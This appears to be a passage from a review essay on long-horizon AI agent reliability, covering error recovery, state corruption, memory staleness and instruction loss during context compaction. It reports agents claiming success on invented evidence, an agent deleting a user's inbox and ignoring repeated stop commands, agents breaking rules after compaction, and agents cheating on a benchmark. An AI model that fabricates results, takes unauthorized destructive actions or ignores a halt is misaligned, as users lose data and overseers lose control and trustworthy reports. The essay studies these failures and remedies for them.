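In one run, GPT-5 had to find a repository and build a website there. A repository is a folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. At step 2, the agent ran a command to search for the repository and move into whatever folder the search returned. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this as success, but it had not moved. A plausible explanation is that the search found nothing, in which case the command would have left the agent in its current folder without an error. The agent then wrote the whole website in the wrong place. Git did not report an error until step 23, when the agent tried to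 save the work and got the message "not a git repository".

The annotators placed lock-in at step 6 of this run. Zhao and colleagues define lock-in by what the agent went on to do, so rescue may still have been possible after that step. Moving finished web pages to another folder is usually easy, and a different agent, or the same one on another attempt, might have recovered later.

Continuing a run from saved points avoids some of this dependence on hindsight. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies the method to 47 failed programming runs, continuing each run many times from different points to estimate the chance of success at each point. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. Four runs were lost within the first five steps, and none at the last step. The agent solved each task between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the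 early losses don't simply reflect tasks it couldn't solve.

In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, and the median recovery took five steps. In the two-state calculation, that median corresponds to a recovery rate of about 0.13 per step. The true rate is probably lower, because this figure leaves out runs that never recovered.

Warnings appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. But the agent responded to at least one warning before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Attention to warnings is therefore a plausible cause of success, although the warnings in failed runs may have been harder to interpret.

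Failures can become harder to see as a run goes on. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success, citing evidence it had invented, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. Someone who reads only the final message of such a run could miss the failure.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a trajectory monitor, a second model that read the beginning of a run and judged whether it had already locked in. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, so a monitor of this kind mostly confirms failures too late to prevent them.

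The first decisive mistake is hard to locate even with the complete record. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of cases, and the benchmark's own method did so in 24.1%.

*Error Trace Regression* uses a statistical method that compares each step with a reference set of healthy runs, then estimates whether the run is heading for failure based on how unusual the step looks and how far the run has progressed. On three benchmarks, the method found 81% of root-cause steps, compared with 47% for a method based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own output and 23% for one based on the final outcome. It also reduced the median distance from the true step by 4.1 steps. The tasks differ from those in *LongRCA Bench*, so 81% and 24.1% aren't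 directly comparable. The 81% also doesn't measure how often the method wrongly identifies a step as the root cause.

### A million steps without an error

If errors become harder to find with time, a harness can try to catch each one before the next step uses it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, it takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 (1,048,575) moves. At 99% reliability per move, the chance of a flawless solution is effectively zero. Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

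Each call to the model handles a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next call. No call includes the full transcript, so the model has almost no history to condition on. The short prompt is also consistent with Ruiqi Zhao's finding that restarting from a correct value restores reliability.

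The harness then asks for the same move several times, until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time. With a required lead of three votes, the harness would choose a wrong move about once in a million decisions, which gives the full puzzle a 34% chance of success. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was only on the order of one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.

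Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes errors about a hundred times rarer in this example, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of model calls therefore grows in proportion to *n* ln *n*, only slightly faster than the task itself. This advantage would be lost if each call handled a larger piece of the task. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% reliability per move, it would get them all right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on the result of a whole chain of additions helped only slightly.

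Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, so the harness also discards suspicious answers. It rejects any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. Even with this filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle. They gave the model a known strategy and tested whether it could carry it out reliably. The method requires a task that divides into small steps, a short description of everything the next step needs, and a model that gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. The vote must also come before the action, or several copies of the agent might each send the same payment.

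Many agent tasks don't meet these conditions. In the Downloads example, ten calls that see only `invoice_03.pdf` and `invoice_03 (1).pdf` could all conclude that the second file is a duplicate. Voting would then make the false conclusion look more certain.

### What stronger models change

Some evidence suggests that better models will make the problem disappear. According to METR (2026), the length of task that the best agents complete half the time has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. By 2026 the best agents had exceeded the range that the test can measure reliably, which METR says ends at 16 hours. Reasoning also greatly improved performance on the running-sum task. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432.

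An agent that can complete half of all 16-hour tasks is still far from dependable. Under a constant hazard, it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 14 minutes. With Ord's later estimate of *k* = 0.6, the figure is about 50 seconds. The two curves agree at 50% by construction but differ by a factor of nearly 17 at 99%, the level at which much practical work takes place. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the method and on any faulty tasks. METR expects reliability at higher levels to improve at a similar pace. On Ord's original assumptions, agents would complete tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they first completed half of them.

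Progress may well make failures rare on tasks of a fixed length, but people tend to hand over longer tasks as agents improve, which can keep the failure rate per task from falling. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from ability. A reliable agent behaves consistently across attempts, copes with unusual conditions and recognizes when it is likely to fail, and greater ability doesn't automatically bring these qualities. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, includes self-correction among the skills missing in about 10,000 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini.

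Success also depends on the harness. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19% of tasks with one harness and 40% with another. Wang, Bai and colleagues also doubt that stronger models alone will be enough, and recommend better planning, checks during execution and memory that reminds the agent of earlier constraints. Their evidence comes from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, which newer models have since surpassed, so it is only weak evidence of how much of the problem remains.

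Success rates on finished tasks don't distinguish an agent that makes few errors from one that repairs many. Ruiqi Zhao suggests that benchmarks that already repeat their runs could improve on this with little extra work by using tasks of different lengths that begin with comparable steps, and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

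## When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

An agent can make many errors and still finish a long task if it repairs them, but it can only repair errors it recognizes. Errors in the agent's own records are especially hard to recognize because the agent uses those records in later steps to check what is true.

### What counts as state corruption

Ordinary software checks the integrity of stored data by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the data, when it saves a file and again when it reads the file. If the two numbers match, the contents are almost certainly unaltered. An agent's notes can pass this check and still be wrong because, as Wang and colleagues point out, their correctness also depends on where they came from and what they mean. Conventional databases can contain false entries too, such as a mistyped address, but agents are more exposed because the model writes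 much of its own state in free text and later reads it as evidence.

State corruption therefore requires both a misleading item in one of the agent's stores and later steps that use it without checking it. These examples from the Downloads folder show three ways an item can mislead.

| Entry in the agent's state | What is wrong with it | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| "`invoice_03 (1).pdf` is a duplicate" | It was never true | Comparing the two files |
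| A list that puts all sixty files in Downloads | It stopped being true when the agent moved the files | Listing the folder again |
| "Invoices older than a year can be deleted" | It came from a web page but looks like the user's own rule | A record of who said it |

A bad guess that the harness never stores is different from corrupted state. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, for example, a wrong move that lost the vote never reached the next call. Asking again can fix such a guess because the new attempt starts from sound state, whereas with corrupted state the model reads the same false entry on every attempt. The distinction is small in practice, since many harnesses add whatever the model writes to the working context, and a guess becomes state immediately.

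### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues, who also analyzed the agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", traced errors through 95 failed runs. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, a public collection of failures by two multi-agent systems on questions for general assistants. Magentic-One produced 29, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialist agents, produced 59. The other seven runs came from MAD, a collection of logs from several systems.

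The researchers described each run in a record with 38 fields. The record starts at the *origin*, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It then lists each step that reused the false state, up to the *symptom*, the step where the agents gave the wrong answer or the run ended. Other fields cover whether anything before the symptom contradicted the error, whether anyone flagged it, and how the agents responded. Each step is linked to its place in the log so readers can check it.

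| Kind of origin | Share of runs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 42% | An agent chose wrongly despite having adequate information |
| Fabrication | 26% | An agent asserted a fact, result or check that it had never obtained |
| Integration | 11% | An agent misread or dropped an observation |
| Coordination | 8% | A handoff between agents went wrong |
| Interface | 7% | A tool or its connection was at fault |
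| Specification | 4% | The task description was defective from the start |
| Environment | 1% | An external system was at fault |

In 71 runs, the fault first damaged the agents' record of the task or of what they knew, such as a plan or a list of facts. Some fabrications were placeholders. For example, an agent might pass the file path `path_to_local_copy` to a tool, which then reported success.

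In the Who&When runs, the error originated a median of 18% of the way through. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of 67% of the run. Agents usually accepted and reported a fabricated fact within a few turns, while a misread observation tended to take longer to produce a visible symptom.

Who&When includes human labels for the decisive mistake in each run. The new study placed the origin of the failure within one step of that label in 52 of the 88 runs. It placed the origin earlier than the label in 37 runs, usually because a plan or fact list already contained the false assumption that the labeled step relied on.

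In 68 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, but in 60 of those runs (88%) the agents did not act on this evidence. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents often responded by replanning or retrying, but no response removed the false state completely, and only four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but relied on the same false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

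The researchers sampled only failed runs, which explains part of this result. A run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected itself would often have succeeded and so been excluded. Most of the successful programming runs studied by Zhao and colleagues included a recovery from an error. The 88% therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore evidence in general.

A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators. The comparison with the human labels gives some support to the location of the origins, but none to the figures on unused evidence. An annotator who has read a failed run to the end may also recognize a contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of it. The runs took place in sandboxes, and in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides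 little evidence about the damage false beliefs cause. Both collections date from 2025, and newer models may use contradicting evidence better.

### Wrong results without an error message

Agents also acquire false beliefs from their tools. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) calls a tool error *silent* when the tool produces wrong output and no error message. The search tool's false report of "0 results" was a silent error.

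*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice faults. Six models worked through 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, the test software introduced one fault. Three of the four types of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth was a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one entry missing. Another model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

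Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors and 58.8% of trials with wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms that coincided with a real error. If false alarms were equally common in all trials, the agents recognized about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the wrong values.

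Models that reason before answering detected faults less often than non-reasoning models from the same family, by 9.3 percentage points on average, although only one of the three pairs showed a robust difference. Telling models to check every result did not improve detection either. The one pair tested this way detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. A short warning did improve detection in *Tools Fail*, but there the models were asked to judge a single output. Kraishan suggests that agents have more trouble noticing an anomaly while carrying out a plan.

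The measure has weaknesses. It counts an agent as missing a wrong value if the agent noticed the value but didn't mention it, and the judging model agreed with a human on 86% of the trials they both coded. The wrong values also had little effect on the final state of the simulated environments. The test software altered only what the agents read, so the more likely harm was a false report to the user.

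*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The false answers arose when the agent accepted bad data the first time it received it, before any retry. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes the same problem in a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026. Its model sometimes turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 automated tests and other checks mostly showed nothing wrong. This is one developer's experience with one system, but it shows that software tests can pass while the agent reports falsehoods.

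### Checking a belief before using it

Public databases also produce silent errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 research databases through their APIs, the interfaces that let programs query them. Eleven had at least one silent fault. Ten of them ignored misnamed filters in queries and returned the unfiltered count without a warning. In the worst case, that count was 691 times too large.

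A harness can detect many such errors without knowing the right answer, because correct counts have to add up. For any two conditions *A* and *B*,

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

where *N* is the number of matching records. Suppose a catalog contains 120 human tissue samples, of which 30 are from the liver. A working database reports 30 liver samples and 90 others, which add up to 120. A database that ignores the liver filter reports 120 both times, and the sum is 240. The harness sends the two extra queries itself, so detection doesn't depend on the model becoming suspicious.

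Dip and colleagues used this check in an experiment where agents had to count matching records in a catalog of 400. Seven openly available models worked with a database that silently returned wrong counts.

| Treatment of a count that fails the check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The harness adds a warning | 70.1% |
| The harness adds a warning, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
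| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% |

The warning's small effect may help explain why the agents left evidence unused in the 95 failed runs. In an earlier version of the test, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, yet they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the warned runs. Some of the failure therefore occurs after the agent has noticed the problem, when it has a doubtful number and no clear permission to leave the question open. Giving permission helped some models much more than others, and their rates of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%. Withholding the count worked for all of them, and it cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% on three newer commercial models.

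These gains come mostly from the protected agents leaving questions unanswered. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, they answered 67% of all tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. The check also misses any error that leaves the sums intact. For example, a catalog that had lost half its records would pass because the remaining counts would still add up.

Some kind of exact check was possible for 61 of the 84 database operations the researchers reviewed. Many beliefs can't be checked with arithmetic, so the agent or harness has to look at the environment again. In the Gemini CLI case, listing the destination folder before moving any files would have been enough.

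### Memories that go out of date

Memory that persists between runs can carry a false belief from one run into many later ones. An entry may also be accurate when the agent writes it and become false later, even though nobody has edited it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize such changes when the user doesn't announce them. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The new message doesn't explicitly contradict the old one, but an assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The researchers placed 400 such cases in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and accuracy varied widely depending on how the question was asked.

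| Type of question | The new message concerns the same fact | The new message concerns a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request that depends on the new situation | 71% | 55% |

The model often identified a fact as out of date when asked directly, but accepted the fact when a question assumed it was still true. Ordinary requests often contain such assumptions, so testing an agent only by asking it whether a memory is still true will overstate how safely the agent uses that memory.

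Better search alone would not solve this. LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new information for 68% to 78% of questions, depending on the question type, but still answered most of those questions wrongly. When new information arrived, LightMem recalled the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. Both versions stayed in memory, and the old one often ranked first in later searches.

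Chao and colleagues therefore built a system that decides which old entries remain valid as soon as new information arrives. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the same team designed both the test and the system. On ordinary requests, the system still succeeded in only 32% of cases where the same fact had changed and 43% of cases where a related fact had changed.

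Outdated memories can be worse than none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, derive a simple condition for this. Let *ξ* be the chance that a search returns an outdated entry, *η* the chance that the agent follows it, and *b* the improvement in the success rate from memories that are still correct. Memory then does more harm than good when

*ξη* > *b*

For example, if a search returns an outdated memory half the time and the agent follows it in 80% of those cases, correct memories would have to raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points to compensate.

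The researchers address this by withdrawing memory entries that later observations contradict. Each entry has a key that identifies its subject, such as the right tool for a certain kind of file. The harness counts the later observations that confirm or contradict the entry, and once the contradictions are strong enough, it moves the entry to an archive that ordinary searches don't cover. In a test where the right tool changed partway through, the success rate after the change was 21.0% with a memory that kept everything, 30.9% with no memory and 95.0% with withdrawal.

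That test used simple deterministic programs instead of a language model, so the 95.0% result shows that the bookkeeping works but is little evidence of how well an agent would do. In another test, a language model answered questions about facts that had been updated. Accuracy was 58.3% when memory kept everything and 89.0% with the withdrawal method, but overwriting each fact with the latest version also gave 89.0%. On questions that required combining several facts, the withdrawal method scored only 4%.

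Such cases are hard partly because a change can invalidate memories stored under other keys. If a user moves to another city, old restaurant suggestions and assumptions about the commute need review too. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that the harness reassesses the others when it gets new evidence about one. The method keeps outdated entries as history, since an agent may need to know where the user used to live.

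### Claims that lose their source

An entry can be true and current but still unsafe to act on. Many agents periodically condense past conversations into short notes, a process called *consolidation*. If an agent reads on a web page that invoices older than a year can be deleted, its note may keep that statement but omit the source. In a later run, the agent may then mistake the statement for permission from the user. This can happen without an attacker planting the statement, which may be good advice for someone else.

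Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this *authority collapse*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a tool, a document or the assistant and the user never endorses it. A later task requires an action based on the claim, and that action is permitted only if the user stated the claim.

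The researchers tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unendorsed claims became entries that implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination stored none of these claims. On average, 17.8% of unendorsed claims gained authority this way, 8.2% entered memory with their limits intact, and the systems left out the other 74.0%. A low rate of authority collapse can therefore just mean that a system remembers little. About two thirds of the claims that the systems stored gained authority they should not have had.

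When agents received entries without any source, they carried out the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, because they had no way to tell the two situations apart. Naming the source in the text of the entry reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the agent may use the entry for reduced them to 5.8%, and using both reduced them to 2.7%. As with the warnings about database counts, information in the text influenced the models much less than one might expect.

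Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system in which a model assigned the labels automatically. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while success on permitted tasks barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. Zero in 350 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. The benchmark uses a simple rule that only the user's own statements authorize an action. If a real user pasted in a colleague's email, it would be less clear whose authority the contents carry.

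A claim labeled with its source can still be wrong, because users can be mistaken and their instructions can go out of date. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also storing the version of the source, the time of the observation, how certain it was, and which conclusions depend on it. This would preserve the difference between "not checked" and "verified", which can be lost in a careless summary.

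Such records also help investigators find where a false belief began. Shah and Kathrotia tested a harness that logs the source and later use of each piece of text as it moves between the agent's stores. In 120 simulated runs with deliberate faults, the full records identified the faulty step 98.3% of the time, compared with 48.3% without the links from each piece of text to its sources and 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. The researchers chose faults that their records were designed to expose, so accuracy on unfamiliar failures would probably be lower.

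Source labels cause a problem when the harness combines several texts into one. A cautious harness gives a summary the trust level of its least trusted source, so one web page can make a long summary of the user's own instructions untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim in the summary.

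## Instructions lost when the context is shortened

A summary can obscure where a claim came from, and it can also omit an instruction. Side constraints are especially vulnerable to omission. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Context Compaction* that removing a side constraint leaves the task's goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable.

### How a summary replaces the history

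Anthropic's *Compaction* documents the process for Claude models. Once the conversation passes a token threshold, 150,000 by default, the model writes a summary. The server then drops everything before the summary, and the model continues from there. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking such summaries, describes compaction as a routine part of long runs, partly because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still fits within the model's limit.

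The full transcript may remain in the session history, as the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Compaction* for its agent-testing software. But an agent that no longer sees a rule has little reason to search for it there.

In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summarizing shortened histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The length of the summary barely depended on the length of the history. One model wrote about 530 tokens for a history of 10,000 and about 630 for one of 100,000, so a summary of almost the same length had to cover ten times as much material, which left less room for any single sentence from the user.

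Anthropic's default prompt tells the model to write down whatever would help it make progress, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." In the Downloads task, the agent could continue smoothly from a summary that gave the number of files already sorted and the next step but omitted "ask before deleting anything".

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models drop constraints because they keep only what they need to continue the task, and they can continue it without the constraints, though not correctly. The wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Models still dropped many constraints when the researchers asked them in the prompt to include those that should persist, and when they were given OpenClaw's prompt, which has a separate heading for constraints.

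### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how it had deleted her email. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says she had asked the agent to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she wrote that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

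Willison's post describes a screenshot of what followed. One of the agent's commands carried the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and ended the processes. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

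Yue made this diagnosis herself, and nobody has independently confirmed it. It fits the difference between the two inboxes, but Yue also mentioned another possible cause. Before the incident, she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, and she thought she might have missed something. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the rule and had violated it. That would contradict the diagnosis, but what agents say about their own past behavior is poor evidence, and this one may have repeated Yue's complaint. The summary that replaced the history could show whether the rule was lost, but none of these accounts reproduces it.

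A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages. Commenters cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* said OpenClaw already recognized a plain "stop". Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). This suggests the earlier version treated her messages as ordinary chat, which would be a fault in the harness separate from any loss during compaction.

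### The same task in the laboratory

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a similar task with 460 emails, more than the agent could read before compaction. The agent, which used the open model gpt-oss-120b, had to read all of them and recommend which to delete, but the request included the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

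| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary omitted the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary included it. One summary described the request for suggestions as a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten.

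The hundred sessions came from only 20 separate runs, because the researchers continued each summary with five differently worded messages, such as "Keep going." The zero before compaction is therefore based on 20 runs, and only five summaries kept the constraint.

Comparing behavior before and after compaction also doesn't isolate the effect of compaction, because the agent has read more of the inbox by then and may have more reason to start deleting. Comparing sessions with and without the constraint restated is cleaner, because both groups started from the same summaries and the same mailbox. Adding one sentence that restated the constraint cut the number of sessions with violations by more than half.

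### How often constraints survive

To test more models and tasks, the same researchers built ConPACT, a test suite with 15 constraints, such as a ban on sending messages for the user. They inserted each constraint into 150 long histories, 50 each of chats, tool use and web research. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. Its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 summaries that both examined.

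On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but this figure is a poor guide to what any particular product would lose, because survival varied widely by method and type of history. One method keeps only the last five turns, so it loses any earlier constraint. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% on average and the other methods together kept about 6%, although the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on longer histories and in fewer trials. Even with the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 98% of constraints on research histories to 7% on chats.

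Summaries lost more constraints when the history was longer and when the constraints appeared earlier in it. On the tool-use histories, the best openly available model kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. That model kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message. The researchers attribute this to distance from the summary request, which comes directly after the history. This is a problem for users, who often state their rules at the start. Marking a constraint as important or repeating it helped somewhat, although the benefit of repetition leveled off by about 30 mentions.

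The researchers also tested whether agents obeyed six of the constraints when free to write a reply or call a tool.

| What the agent could read | Cases in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 31.8% |
| Summary followed by the constraint | 99.7% |

Let *c* be the compliance rate. The share of a constraint's effect that survives compaction is

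(*c*<sub>summary</sub> − *c*<sub>without</sub>) / (*c*<sub>reminder</sub> − *c*<sub>without</sub>)

With the figures in the table, this is 4.0 / 71.9, or about 6%. The agent also obeyed much more reliably after a summary and a reminder than with the full history, so avoiding compaction is not enough to make it follow a rule given much earlier.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. Chen gave agents workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something a rule forbade. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was in context. After compaction, they broke one in 30% of trials, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

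Chen then edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left out the rule and in none when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1's good result in the main test also depended on which model wrote the summary. As an agent, it broke rules in 7% of trials with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek, although each figure comes from only 15 trials.

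Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database, by only 6. Models often follow those norms even without an explicit rule, so a test that covered only those norms would largely miss the problem.

The summaries in Chen's main test were deliberately short. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%, so the 30% figure probably overstates the risk for products that allow longer summaries. But violations rose to 78% after four successive compactions, and a long run may well need that many.

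### Good scores without the rules

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer tasks, using the programming harness OpenCode. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. Yet the threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on a test of replicating research papers.

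Summaries omitted the rules much more often. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. The instructions forbid copying the original or using the internet, and require an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the previous one, so there is no obvious way to recover an omitted rule. The mix of models may also explain part of the increase, since the GPT models compacted more often than Claude and omitted more rules each time. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

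Scores can stay high after compaction because they measure the required outcome, *G* in the specification from the first section, and the agent can recover most of its progress toward *G* by reading its files and running the tests. But the set of authorized actions, *A*, may exist only in the working context. An agent can list the Downloads folder to see which invoices it has moved, but the instruction to ask before deleting one isn't stored there. A benchmark that scores only the finished folder or program won't detect the loss of that instruction.

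Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real sessions between users and a programming agent. Of 269 constraints users had stated, 81% survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the constraints that described features to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change or do. The overall survival rate is much higher than ConPACT's 17%, partly because many of these constraints described the product. ConPACT also inserts constraints into conversations that may be unrelated, which probably makes the constraints easier to overlook.

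The evidence that these losses lead stronger models to break rules is weaker. Some agents cheated on ProgramBench, but they began before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they started. The researchers suggest that cheating may even cause the omission, because an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to restate the rule. They also didn't measure whether the omissions changed the outcome of the real sessions. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that newer models may keep more rules.

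### Keeping the rule in view

The simplest remedy is to ask explicitly for constraints to be kept. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added this request to Anthropic's default prompt and tested it on the chat histories. Retention rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another, so most constraints were still lost.

With *pinning*, the harness stores the constraint separately and adds it word for word after every compaction, so keeping it doesn't depend on the summarizer. In Chen's main tests, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and used only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the constraint was part of the full history.

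Existing software partly supports this. Anthropic lets developers pause after compaction and reinsert instructions. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, they can also keep recent turns word for word, although this wouldn't preserve a rule given in the first message. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds general instructions and which many harnesses don't compact. But a user who adds a rule during a conversation normally does so in the chat.

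Pinning also requires a way to decide which sentences to keep. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and adds lasting constraints to a separate list. This preserved 90% to 95% of constraints, depending on the kind of history. When an agent had to choose between a response that followed the constraints and one that broke them, its accuracy rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

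The extractor missed about 12% of constraints about actions, such as asking for approval, which was its worst result for any category. The researchers also don't describe a step for removing an entry. If the user later let the agent make deletions without asking, the old rule might stay on the list and conflict with the new one.

With *masking*, the harness shortens the context by replacing old tool results with a short placeholder, but leaves the user's messages unchanged. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that clears the oldest results first. In the laboratory inbox, emails made up most of the text, so masking would probably have freed most of the space without changing the constraint.

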